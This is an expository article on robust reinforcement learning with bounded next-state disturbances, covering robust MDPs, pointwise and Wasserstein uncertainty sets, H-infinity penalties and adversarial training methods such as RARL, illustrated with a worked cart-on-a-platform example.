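# Bounded next-state disturbances in robust reinforcement learning

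## Background: nominal models, robust decision processes and next-state sets

Robust reinforcement learning looks for decision rules that keep working when the world differs from their training environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves a decision rule by trial and error, and for robots the trials usually take place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage. A robust method adds an adversary, a mathematical opponent that may alter the environment within set limits, and trains the rule to do as well as possible against it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, groups the methods by what the adversary controls: transitions between states, external forces on the system, the agent's actions, or the agent's observations. Bounded next-state disturbances belong to the first group. The adversary may move the system's next state away from the simulator's prediction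 by at most a fixed distance ε.

### Decision processes and values

The standard model of a task with successive decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition kernel P, which gives the probability of each next state s′ given s and a. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

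For example, a controller might move a cart along a straight platform. The state is the cart's position in metres, and the action is the displacement the controller orders for the next step, up to 0.20 m in either direction. The reward at each step equals the cart's current position, but the platform ends at 2.11 m, and a cart that passes the end falls off and receives no further reward. If the cart moves exactly as ordered, an order of 0.10 m takes it from 2.00 m to 2.10 m.

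A policy's return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, also reads 1 − γ as the probability that the process stops at each step. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s, and for the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

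V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }, with s′ drawn from P(·|s,a).

The value of a state is the reward now plus the discounted value of the state the best action leads to. With γ = 0.9, the cart's best plan is to drive to 2.11 m and stay there. Staying there is worth 2.11 / (1 − 0.9) = 21.1. From 2.00 m the cart reaches that point in one step, so V(2.00) = 2.00 + 0.9 × 21.1 = 20.99.

The equation can be solved by starting from any guess for V, computing the right-hand side at every state, and repeating with the result as the new guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge to the unique value function. For finite sets of states and actions, Grand-Clément proves that choosing the maximising action in each state is then optimal from every starting state. Policies that use memory of the past or randomisation cannot do better.

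### The nominal model and the real system

The optimal policy parks the cart on the edge of the platform, which is sensible only if the cart goes exactly where the equations predict.

The nominal model gives the predictions that the learner starts from. In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026), it is the transition kernel of the training environment. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a simulator of the real system or a factory-set approximation. It can also be an estimate from recorded transitions, or a neural network fitted to them. When the nominal model is deterministic, it is a function f that maps a state s and an action a to the predicted next state f(s,a).

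*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many reasons why simulators differ from reality. Most simulators treat bodies and joints as perfectly rigid, but real links bend and real joints have play. Contact is harder to model because materials deform and friction changes with speed, so simulators save computing time by approximating it with points, springs and linearised friction. Mass and friction are difficult to measure and drift as parts wear. Few simulators model the battery, although a drop in its voltage immediately lowers the torque the motors can deliver. Even with perfect physics, a simulator would accumulate small integration errors because it advances time in finite steps.

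Training can make the problem worse, because a policy may get its high simulated score by exploiting these inaccuracies, as the cart's policy does at the edge. *Physical AI* (2026) states that a gap of any kind grows in closed loop, where each action depends on a state that earlier errors have shifted. It recommends testing for errors in the dynamics by replaying identical commands in simulation and on the hardware and comparing the responses.

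Aljalbout and colleagues define the dynamics gap as the distance between the simulated and real distributions of next states, averaged over the states and actions that occur on the real system. This average is suited to comparing two simulators, but it does not limit the error in any single step, and a single step can determine whether a cart near an edge goes over it.

### Robust decision processes

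A robust MDP replaces the single kernel P with an uncertainty set 𝒫, a collection of kernels that the designer regards as possible. If R(π,P) is the return of policy π under kernel P, the problem is to find

sup over π of inf over P in 𝒫 of R(π,P).

The outer problem is to choose a policy, and the inner problem is the adversary's choice of the kernel in 𝒫 that minimizes that policy's return. If the true dynamics lie in 𝒫, the policy's actual return is guaranteed to be at least its worst-case value. This guarantee is of little use when 𝒫 is so large that every policy has a very poor worst case, so the disturbance needs a bound.

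With an arbitrary uncertainty set, the problem is much harder to solve than an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément shows that computing the worst-case return of even one fixed policy is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, and that the best policy may need to depend on the history as well as the current state. The problem is hard because the adversary's choices at different states are linked. Suppose the cart's wheels are slightly smaller than the simulator assumes, by an unknown amount. Every move then falls short in the same proportion, so the shortfall at 1.90 m determines the shortfall at 2.00 m. An adversary choosing the wheel size must therefore consider its effect at all states together.

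Rectangularity removes the links. It is the assumption that the adversary's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at any other, so that 𝒫 is a product of separate sets 𝒫(s,a). (Grand-Clément also treats a weaker version, in which choices are independent across states but may be tied across the actions in one state.) A rectangular set lets the cart fall short at 1.90 m and overshoot at 2.00 m, which no single wheel size could produce. The assumption therefore tends to make the policy more cautious than the physics warrants. What it buys is a step-by-step solution with the robust Bellman operator, which turns a value function V into a new one:

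(𝒯V)(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ · inf over p in 𝒫(s,a) of E[V(s′)] }, with s′ drawn from p.

The robust update differs from the ordinary one only in the infimum, which replaces the nominal distribution with the worst one in the set. Kim and Sreenath explain that, under rectangularity and standard technical conditions, the operator still shrinks errors by the factor γ, so repeated updates converge to the robust value function. The update for evaluating a fixed policy, rather than searching for the best one, replaces the maximum with an average over the policy's actions.

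The inner problem is now local, but it can still be hard to solve. In a continuous state space, it requires a search over 𝒫(s,a), a set of probability distributions in an infinite-dimensional space.

### Next-state sets

For a deterministic nominal model f, the next-state set at state s and action a is

B(s,a) = { s′ : ‖s′ − f(s,a)‖ ≤ ε }.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a vector. If the state includes both position and velocity, the norm also settles how many metres count for as much as one metre per second. The number ε is the radius. The adversary picks a point in B(s,a), the system moves there, and the next step begins from that point. Since each state and action has its own ball, the construction is rectangular. The infimum over distributions becomes a minimum over states:

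V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ · min over s′ in B(s,a) of V(s′) }.

When the cart is at 2.00 m and the order is 0.10 m, the predicted position is 2.10 m. With ε = 0.02 m, the next-state set runs from 2.08 m to 2.12 m. Part of that interval lies beyond the end of the platform, where the value is zero. The nominal update gives this order a score of 2.00 + 0.9 × 21.09, or about 20.98, while the robust update gives it 2.00 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.00.

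The robust policy aims for 2.09 m instead, the furthest target whose whole interval stays on the platform. The worst the adversary can then do is hold the cart back at 2.07 m on every step, which gives a return of 2.07 / 0.1 = 20.7. If the simulator is exact, the cart sits at 2.09 m and the return is 20.9, about one per cent less than the nominal policy's 21.1. In exchange, no error of up to 2 cm can push the cart off the platform.

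In this construction, the adversary moves the cart itself, whereas an observation disturbance changes only the position the agent reads.

Many nominal models are stochastic: the same state and action can lead to several next states. The construction carries over one sample at a time. Draw a next state s̃ from the nominal distribution p₀(·|s,a), and then let the adversary move it by at most ε. The expected value in the update becomes

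E[ min over s′ with ‖s′ − s̃‖ ≤ ε of V(s′) ], with s̃ drawn from p₀(·|s,a).

*Learning Robust Policy against Disturbance in Transition Dynamics via State-Conservative Policy Optimization* (Kuang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses this form and proves that the resulting operator still has a unique solution for a fixed policy. If the nominal model moves the cart to 2.05 m or 2.09 m with equal probability, the adversary chooses one position from 2.03–2.07 m and one from 2.07–2.11 m, and the update averages the worst value from each interval. The adversary cannot change how often each nominal position occurs.

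A bounded next-state disturbance is also a change in the dynamics in the ordinary sense. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (2022) writes the disturbed next state as the sum of the model's prediction, random noise and an extra term β of bounded length, and treats β as another unknown model parameter.

### Pointwise and average bounds

A pointwise bound allows the sampled next state in each transition to move by at most ε. Much of the literature instead uses the Wasserstein distance to limit the average displacement.

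*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) explains the idea with two piles of sand. To turn one distribution into another, one needs a transport plan T(x,y), which specifies how much probability mass travels from y to x. Neufeld and Sester (2022), in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, define the distance of order q on a finite state space as

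W_q(p, p₀) = ( min over plans T of Σ ‖x − y‖^q · T(x,y) )^(1/q).

For q = 1, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. A Wasserstein uncertainty set contains every distribution within distance ε of the nominal one. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the resulting trade-off for the adversary, which can move a large mass only a short way but can move a small mass far.

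Suppose the cart aims for 2.05 m and falls only if it travels just over 0.06 m too far. A pointwise bound of 0.02 m rules this out. An average bound of 0.02 m allows it with a probability of almost one third, because one third of 0.06 is 0.02. In general, if the nominal model predicts a single next state, an adversary with budget ε can send a fraction (ε/D)^q of the mass to a distance D greater than ε. With q = 2 the cart's risk falls to about one ninth, and as q grows it goes to zero. The limit is the distance W_∞, which measures the largest displacement in the transport plan rather than an average. *Distributionally Robust Bottleneck Combinatorial Problems* (2020) describes W_∞ sets around N equally likely data points, where the worst distribution also sits on N points, each within the radius of one of the originals. This matches the rule of moving each sample by at most ε. *Optimal Transport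 for Machine Learners* (2025) makes the same distinction between average-budget and worst-displacement sets.

At equal ε, the average bound therefore allows the adversary every disturbance that the pointwise bound allows, plus rare long jumps. The two bounds coincide when all the dynamics in the set are deterministic, as both Kuang and colleagues and *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty* (2024) point out, because all the probability mass then moves to a single next state. A deterministic simulator alone is not enough because, as Kuang and colleagues note, a random transition can be close to a deterministic one in Wasserstein distance and still have a small chance of ending far away.

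Other uncertainty sets limit changes in probability without regard to distance. The most common is the Kullback-Leibler ball, which limits the average logarithm of the ratio between new and nominal probabilities. This divergence is infinite if the new distribution gives any probability to an outcome that has none under the nominal model, so the adversary can only reweight outcomes that the nominal model already produces. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) observes that when the nominal model has a single possible next state, the ball contains only that model. A cart trained this way on a deterministic simulator would therefore still park on the edge.

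## Why the disturbance must be bounded

Control engineers designed for bounded disturbances decades before reinforcement learning adopted the idea. Witsenhausen (1968), in *A minimax control problem for sampled linear systems*, studied a linear system in which the control and the disturbance are both bounded and the controller reads the state only at fixed sampling times. Every control law has a maximum cost over the permitted disturbances. Witsenhausen called this maximum the law's guaranteed performance and looked for the law that minimizes it.

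Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, worked in discrete time with systems of the form

x′ = f(x,u) + g(w), with w in a known bounded set W.

Here u is the control, which corresponds to the action. In the simplest case, g(w) = w and W is the ball ‖w‖ ≤ ε, so the possible next states form the next-state set around f(x,u). Bertsekas and Rhodes assumed nothing about how likely each w is. Because a guarantee has to hold for every disturbance, they treated "Nature" as an adversary that chooses w after seeing the control.

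Their problem was to bring the state into a target set, or to keep it inside one at every step. If the next state must lie in a set X, then the predicted state f(x,u) must lie in the smaller set

E = { z : z + g(w) is in X for every w in W }.

The cart of the previous examples must stay at or below 2.11 m. With ε = 0.02 m, the upper end of E is 2.11 − 0.02 = 2.09 m, the position the robust policy aimed for. The states from which some control reaches E then become the target for the step before, and the calculation repeats backwards to the first step. E may be empty, in which case no controller can guarantee that the cart stays within the limit.

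*Probabilistic Alternating Simulations for Policy Synthesis in Uncertain Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (Badings and Abate, 2025) models such systems as robust MDPs with continuous states. One player chooses the action, an adversary chooses the disturbance from a set, and their choices together determine the distribution of the next state. The adversary can choose a new disturbance at each step, which is conservative in the same way as rectangularity. Badings and Abate accept this because modelling a parameter as constant but unknown would make the state only partly observable and the problem far harder.

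### An adversary without a bound

Suppose that w may be any vector at all. The consequences depend on whether a single step can cost an unlimited amount.

With a quadratic loss, the usual choice in control, the loss at each step is the squared distance of the state from zero. If the controller picks u and the adversary picks w, the loss at the next step is ‖f(x,u) + w‖². For any u, the adversary can make this loss arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough w, and later controls cannot reduce a loss already incurred. Every policy therefore has infinite worst-case loss, so the criterion gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

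With rewards between −R and R, no return can fall below −R/(1 − γ), so the worst case stays finite. But if the adversary can reach every state from every other, the robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ · inf over all s′ of V(s′) }.

The infimum no longer involves s or a. Call it m and move it outside the maximum:

V(s) = maxₐ r(s,a) + γm.

Taking the infimum over s on both sides gives m = infₛ maxₐ r(s,a) / (1 − γ). The value function exists and is unique, but the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward. Planning has no effect, because the adversary sends the system to the worst state whatever the policy does.

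An unbounded adversary throws the cart off the platform in the first step. Every action at 2.00 m then has the value 2.00 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.00, so the update gives the same value to driving toward the edge and backing away from it. If the designer also adds a small penalty for the energy used in each move, the best policy is never to move.

*Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* calls the unconstrained problem ill-defined. That is literally true of the quadratic case, whereas with bounded rewards the problem has a solution of no practical use. (Unlimited observation disturbances are just as damaging, since they can hide the state from the agent completely.)

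### What a closed, bounded set provides

If V is continuous, the ball B(s,a) contains a worst next state, which an algorithm can search for and a designer can inspect. This is because the ball is non-empty, closed and bounded in a finite-dimensional space, so it is compact, and a continuous function on a non-empty compact set has a minimum. Lower semicontinuity, which allows V to jump downwards at a point but not upwards, is also enough.

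The disturbance set must be both closed and bounded to guarantee that a worst-case next state exists. If the rule were ‖w‖ < ε rather than ‖w‖ ≤ ε, the adversary could hold a cart aimed at 2.09 m back to a position arbitrarily close to 2.07 m, but never to 2.07 m itself. The infimum would be the same, but no permitted state would attain it. A minimum can also fail to exist when the set is unbounded. For example, 1/(1 + x²) has infimum zero on the whole real line but never reaches it.

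Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for whole transition kernels when states and actions are finite. The return depends continuously on the kernel, so a compact uncertainty set contains a worst-case kernel for every policy. If the set is convex and rectangular but not closed, an optimal policy can still use a fixed rule for each state, but it may have no worst-case kernel.

In continuous spaces there is one more thing to check. Continuity of V guarantees a minimum in one update, but the next update works on 𝒯V, which must be continuous too. The ball makes this easy. Its worst value is

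min over ‖w‖ ≤ ε of V(f(s,a) + w),

and w ranges over the same compact set in every state. If V and f are continuous, this minimum varies continuously with s and a. With a continuous reward and a compact set of actions, the maximum over actions exists and is continuous in s. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) follows this route for sets of kernels, using Berge's maximum theorem, the general result about how an optimum changes when the problem changes. There the uncertainty set itself must vary continuously with the state. A radius that jumped from 0.02 m to 0.2 m at some position could make the worst-case value jump there as well.

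When the disturbance w is random, *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (2026) puts the ball around the distribution of w instead of around the next state. The corresponding condition is weak continuity, which means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function of the next state changes continuously with the state, the action and the distribution of w.

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) assume that the reward value function is lower semicontinuous and note that neural networks give continuous value functions in practice. They also assume that a worst-case transport plan exists, for which a compact state space is sufficient. The cart's exact value function does not meet the continuity condition because it drops from about 21 to zero at the edge. Each of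 the cart's next-state sets still contains a worst state, because every position beyond the edge has value zero, but the general theorem does not guarantee this.

The second benefit usually credited to these sets is the contraction by γ, which makes repeated updates converge. The proof is short. Let V and W be two bounded value functions, and let d be the largest difference between them at any state. Then for every s′,

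V(s′) ≤ W(s′) + d.

Taking the infimum of both sides over the same set B(s,a) preserves the inequality:

inf V(s′) ≤ inf W(s′) + d.

Multiplying by γ, adding r(s,a) and maximising over a gives

(𝒯V)(s) ≤ (𝒯W)(s) + γd.

Swapping V and W gives the reverse inequality, so 𝒯V and 𝒯W differ by at most γd at every state. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, 𝒯 therefore has a unique fixed point. With γ = 0.9, 44 updates reduce the initial error a hundredfold.

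The argument requires B(s,a) only to be non-empty and to be the same set for V and W, not to be bounded or closed. Bounded rewards ensure that 𝒯 maps bounded functions to bounded functions, so d is finite. The unbounded adversary's operator therefore also contracts by γ and converges to the useless greedy solution above, so the convergence of a robust algorithm is not evidence that its uncertainty set is sensible.

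Grand-Clément remarks that the contraction does not require rectangularity either. Rectangularity instead ensures that the fixed point is the worst-case value of an actual policy.

### Average bounds and fast-growing losses

A bound on average displacement leaves single displacements unlimited, so on an unbounded space part of the original trouble can return. Suppose the nominal model predicts x = 0 and the loss is x². Let the adversary choose any distribution within Wasserstein-1 distance ε of that prediction. As with the cart, it can send a fraction ε/D of the probability to a distant point D and leave the rest at zero. The expected loss is

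(ε/D) × D² = εD,

which grows without limit as D does. With ε = 0.02 and D = 100, the adversary uses a probability of 0.0002 and causes an expected loss of 2. With D = 10,000 the loss is 200. Reducing ε to any other positive number does not help.

A Wasserstein-2 ball limits the mean squared displacement to ε². If the predicted state is zero, the expected loss equals the mean squared displacement, so it is at most ε². If the prediction is another point x, the largest expected loss is (|x| + ε)². A pointwise bound gives the same maximum, because the worst disturbance moves the state by ε directly away from zero.

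Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, state the general condition. For a loss Ψ, a reference point ζ and a Wasserstein distance of order p, they define the growth rate

κ = lim sup of [Ψ(ξ) − Ψ(ζ)] / d(ξ,ζ)ᵖ as the distance d(ξ,ζ) goes to infinity.

If κ is infinite, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive radius. For the squared loss, κ is infinite when the distance has order p = 1, because x²/|x| grows without bound, but κ = 1 when p = 2. The worst-case expected loss can therefore be finite at a positive radius only if p is at least the order at which the loss grows.

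The worst-case expected loss can be finite even if no permitted distribution attains it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives an example on the real line, with order 1 and a prediction of zero, where the worst-case risk is ε but every permitted distribution falls short of it. This happens with the loss max(0, |x| − 1), for which moving a fraction ε/D of the probability from 0 to D gives an expected loss of ε − ε/D, which approaches ε as D grows but never reaches it. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025), the worst case is finite if the loss grows no faster than the transport cost. A worst distribution is guaranteed to exist if the loss is upper semicontinuous and grows strictly more slowly than that cost, and if the set of points within any given transport cost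 is compact.

On a bounded state space, Gao and Kleywegt set κ to zero, and infinite losses cannot occur. This is often the relevant case, because many simulators clip their states and many tasks have bounded rewards. The strength of the Wasserstein-1 adversary then depends on the size of the space as well as the radius. If x can go no further than 100, this adversary with ε = 0.02 causes a loss of 2 from a prediction of zero, while the pointwise adversary causes a loss of 0.0004. Widening the simulator's limits would strengthen only the Wasserstein-1 adversary.

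A pointwise bound avoids this dependence because it replaces each outcome with the worst one nearby. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves that, for a W_∞ ball on a compact space with an upper semicontinuous loss, the worst-case expected loss equals the nominal expectation of the largest loss within the radius of each outcome. Adversarial training minimises the same quantity by training a model on the worst small change to each data point.

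### Bounded sets that are still too large

Disturbances that are harmless in one step can add up. Consider the system

x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ ε.

Without control, the state grows by 20 per cent at each step. The controller has to counter both that growth and the disturbance. We want to find the intervals |x| ≤ X in which it can keep the state forever.

At x = X the controller does best with u = −1, and the adversary replies with w = ε. The next state is 1.2X − 1 + ε, which is no greater than X exactly when

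X ≤ (1 − ε)/0.2 = 5(1 − ε).

The interval's half-width X must also be at least ε, because the adversary can shift the state by ε in either direction from wherever the controller aims. Together these conditions are sufficient, since they let the controller aim within X − ε of zero from any point in the interval. The largest interval in which the controller can keep the state is therefore |x| ≤ 5(1 − ε). Such an interval exists only if ε ≤ 5(1 − ε), which means ε ≤ 5/6, or about 0.83.

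With no disturbance, the controller can keep the state within |x| ≤ 5. The limit falls to 2.5 at ε = 0.5 and to 1.25 at ε = 0.75. At ε = 0.9, the controller cannot keep the state within any interval, although the control is still stronger than the disturbance. The formula would give |x| ≤ 0.5, but a disturbance of up to 0.9 in either direction can push the state out of that interval whatever the control.

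Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, gives the general theory. Let R(X) be the set of states in X from which some control keeps the next state in X against every disturbance. The controller can keep the state in X forever from every starting state in X if and only if R(X) = X. Otherwise, applying R repeatedly removes the states from which the adversary can force the state out of X in one step, then in two, and so on. In the scalar example, each round changes the limit on |x| from L to (L + 1 − ε)/1.2, unless that is larger than L. Starting from |x| ≤ 4 with ε = 0.5, the limits are 3.75, 3.54 and 3.37, and they approach 2.5. With ε = 0.9, the limit drops to 0.89 after 12 rounds, and the next round leaves no states. Wherever the system starts, the controller cannot guarantee that it will stay within |x| ≤ 4 for the next 13 steps.

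Bertsekas shows that, under a compactness condition, the shrinking regions converge to the largest region in which the controller can keep the state forever. The condition holds when X and the set of controls are compact, f is continuous, and the disturbance is added to the predicted state. Without the condition, the controller in some systems can keep the state inside X for any finite number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever.

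These thresholds also apply to a reinforcement learning task in which the agent earns 1 for each step it spends in |x| ≤ 4 and the task ends when it leaves. For ε between 0.83 and 4, the adversary can always force the agent out eventually, though a good policy may delay this. Once ε exceeds 4, the next-state set is wider than the permitted interval, so the adversary can end the task in one step after any action. Every action then scores 1, which is the same failure that an unbounded adversary causes, even though the bound is finite.

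A quadratic loss fails sooner. If ε is above 5/6, the adversary can push the state past 5(1 − ε) in one step and keep pushing it outwards. The distance beyond that point grows by a factor of at least 1.2 per step, so its square grows by a factor of at least 1.44. With γ = 0.9, the discounted loss grows by a factor of about 1.30 per step (0.9 × 1.44), and its sum is infinite under every policy. Bounding the disturbance keeps the loss at each step finite, but whether the sum is finite depends on the radius, the strength of the controls and the stability of the system.

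### Penalising the disturbance: H-infinity control

The alternative to a cap is a price. H-infinity control, a branch of control theory concerned with worst-case disturbances, lets w take any value but charges the adversary for its size. In a single step with loss (x + w)² and price λ, the adversary solves

max over w of (x + w)² − λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w = x/(λ − 1), and substituting this back gives a maximum of

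λx² / (λ − 1), for λ > 1.

Suppose an adversary adds w to the state x to maximize the loss (x + w)² minus a penalty λw². If λ < 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty and the maximum is infinite. At λ = 1, it is infinite except at x = 0. With λ = 5, the adversary adds 0.25x and the maximum is 1.25x². With λ = 1.1, it adds 10x and the maximum is 11x². The penalty therefore needs a minimum strength, which depends on future losses. If those losses total M times the squared state, the threshold is M instead of 1, so a penalty that is strong enough for one step may be too weak for a long task.

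Morimoto and Doya, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000), brought this method into reinforcement learning. They started from the idea behind next-state sets, that a modelling error makes the real state deviate from the predicted one and can therefore be treated as a disturbance to the model. They warned that such disturbances can be strongly correlated, which makes Gaussian noise a poor substitute.

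The H-infinity guarantee limits how much the control loop amplifies disturbances into output errors. If the penalised maximum is no more than zero when the system starts at rest, the total squared error never exceeds λ times the total squared disturbance, so the amplification factor is at most √λ. The small gain theorem extends this guarantee to modelling errors, which turn output errors back into disturbances. If the modelling error is stable and its own amplification factor is below 1/√λ, the whole loop remains stable.

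Morimoto and Doya worked in continuous time and added the charge to the reward, so that the agent earns extra for withstanding a large disturbance. The optimal value satisfies

V(x)/τ = max over u of min over w of { r(x,u) + λ‖w‖² + (∂V/∂x) · f(x,u,w) },

where τ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight and f now gives the rate of change of the state. They note that there is no solution if the penalty is too small. In their model-free version, one function approximator (the actor) learns the control, a second (the disturber) learns the disturbance, and a third (the critic) learns the value. The critic's prediction errors train all three. When the effect of w on the dynamics is known and linear, no disturber is necessary. The worst w points in the direction in which it lowers the value fastest, and its length is proportional to the slope of the value and inversely proportional to λ.

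They tested the method on a simulated pendulum. Near the upright position, where the dynamics are almost linear, the learned value function converged to the exact H-infinity solution, and the actor and disturber came close to theirs. The harder task was to swing the pendulum up from below. Morimoto and Doya trained a robust and a standard controller on a 1 kg pendulum with friction coefficient 0.01, then changed the mass to 3 kg and the friction to 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, and the standard one failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller needed fewer swings. This is a clear demonstration, but the comparison rests on one altered pendulum and one penalty, λ = 0.22² ≈ 0.05. (That λ lies below 1 is no contradiction, since the threshold depends on the scale of the rewards and on the dynamics.)

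The penalty and the average bound are closely related. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball equals the solution of a penalised problem, with the price chosen to make the total as small as possible. For the squared loss, order 2 and a single predicted state x, the formula is

min over λ > 1 of { λε² + λx²/(λ − 1) }.

The minimum is at λ = 1 + |x|/ε, and its value is (|x| + ε)², the worst case found earlier. A fixed radius ε thus corresponds to a λ that changes with the state. With ε = 0.1, λ is 11 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 0.1.

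A fixed penalty weight λ corresponds to a disturbance radius of |x|/(λ − 1), so the penalised adversary does nothing at x = 0 and pushes harder as the state moves away from zero. Under a hard bound, the adversary can use the full radius ε in any state. A designer who knows that the simulator errs by at most 2 cm per step can set ε to 2 cm, but no single λ expresses that limit. The penalty fits better when errors grow with the state, as they do when a model's gain is wrong by a few per cent.

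For linear systems with quadratic costs, the two approaches partly agree. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings solve the finite-horizon problem with bounded disturbances in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*. The optimal controller is the linear H-infinity controller for initial states in a region around zero, and it is nonlinear outside that region. For very large initial states, it approaches the ordinary linear-quadratic regulator, which ignores the adversary, because a bounded disturbance matters little when the state is far from zero.

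## Disturbing the simulator: forces, parameters and Wasserstein balls

H-infinity control penalizes the adversary for the size of its disturbance. Engineers often know a limit instead, such as a mass that is uncertain by 10% or a wind force of at most a few newtons. Three systems from 2017 to 2022 use limits of this kind to bound the changes to the simulator's forces or parameters, which in turn determines how far the next state can shift.

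### From a wrong mass to a wrong next state

Suppose the controller now pushes the cart with a force of up to 10 N and holds each push for 0.05 s. Without friction, a push F changes the velocity of a cart of mass m by 0.05F/m. The full 10 N adds 0.50 m/s to a 1 kg cart and 0.455 m/s to a 1.1 kg cart. If the simulator assumes 1 kg and the real cart weighs 1.1 kg, the next velocity is wrong by at most 0.0455 m/s, so a next-state set with ε = 0.046 m/s covers the error. If the cart might instead weigh 0.9 kg, ε has to increase to about 0.056 m/s.

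A policy trained against this set is protected from the wrong mass and from any other fault that shifts the velocity by at most ε. But the set contains much more than mass errors. A heavier cart's velocity falls short of the simulator's prediction by about 0.0045 m/s for each newton of push, so the error always opposes the push and is zero when no force acts. The set allows an error of up to 0.046 m/s even when no force acts, and in a new direction at every step. Over one second of coasting, which is 20 steps, these errors can change the velocity by 0.92 m/s.

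Under a steady push, the position error at the end of a step is half the step length times the velocity error, or about 0.0011 m for the 1.1 kg cart. But a ball that weights a metre the same as a metre per second also lets the adversary shift the cart by 0.046 m without changing its velocity, which no steady force can do.

### Bounded forces

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats a modelling error as an extra force on the system. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, the difference amounts to extra forces at the contact points, opposing the motion. The idea comes from H-infinity control, but the paper caps the force its adversary can apply instead of penalising its size.

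Their method, RARL, trains two neural-network policies. The protagonist performs the task, and the adversary applies forces at points chosen by the designer. At each step, both read the state and act at the same time, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the protagonist's. Training alternates between improving the protagonist for a number of iterations against a frozen adversary and improving the adversary against a frozen protagonist. The maximum force limits the disturbance, as the radius does for a next-state set. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the protagonist from succeeding, as happens when a next-state set is too large.

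"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, RARL, on five tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. In the Hopper task, the adversary applies a two-dimensional force to the foot of a one-legged robot with an 11-dimensional state. In HalfCheetah, it applies two-dimensional forces to the torso and both feet of a planar two-legged robot with a 17-dimensional state, for six dimensions of force in all.

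These forces reach only part of a next-state set. Write F(s,a,w) for the next state when the adversary adds the force w, so that F(s,a,0) is the nominal prediction f(s,a). Over a short step without new contacts,

F(s,a,w) ≈ f(s,a) + G(s)·w,

where the matrix G(s) converts a force into a change of state and depends on the robot's posture. For the Hopper, G(s) has 11 rows and two columns. As w runs through its permitted values, the next state covers a two-dimensional patch inside an 11-dimensional ball. In mid-air, for instance, a push on the foot adds momentum to the robot as a whole, whereas an error in the damping of the hip only passes momentum between torso and leg. No push on the foot can reproduce that error within one step, although later steps spread the effects of a push to other parts of the state.

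The advantage of this restriction is that a real force could cause any disturbance in the patch. Pinto and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the system to aim the adversary at the protagonist's weak points. The guarantee then depends on the designer's guess about where the errors will enter.

The 2017 results looked strong, but Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update may change the policy and is not designed for robustness. They trained 50 policies per task with each algorithm. On the four harder tasks, RARL's average return was higher even with no disturbance. The best single RARL policy scored higher than the best TRPO policy on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and the two-legged Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Hopper (3,590 against 3,614) and Swimmer (354 against 358). RARL policies also kept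 more of their return when the torso's mass or the friction differed from training.

### A Wasserstein ball around the simulator

Two years later Abdullah, Ren and colleagues, in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the adversary change the simulator itself. The simulator has a vector of parameters φ, such as densities, joint damping and friction, with reference values φ₀. With θ for the weights of the policy network, the starting point is

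max over θ of min over φ of E[return].

This is the unconstrained problem that Abdullah and colleagues call ill-defined, so they confine φ to a ball around the reference simulator:

W₂²( P_φ(·|s,a), P_φ₀(·|s,a) ) ≤ ε for every s and a.

Because the Wasserstein distance is squared, the constraint prevents any next state in a deterministic simulator from moving by more than √ε. The bound is pointwise, but a single φ must produce all the displacements.

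With continuous states and actions, the condition imposes infinitely many constraints. Abdullah and colleagues relax these to a single constraint, that the average of W₂² over states and actions be at most ε. They collect the states and actions by taking uniformly random actions in the reference simulator.

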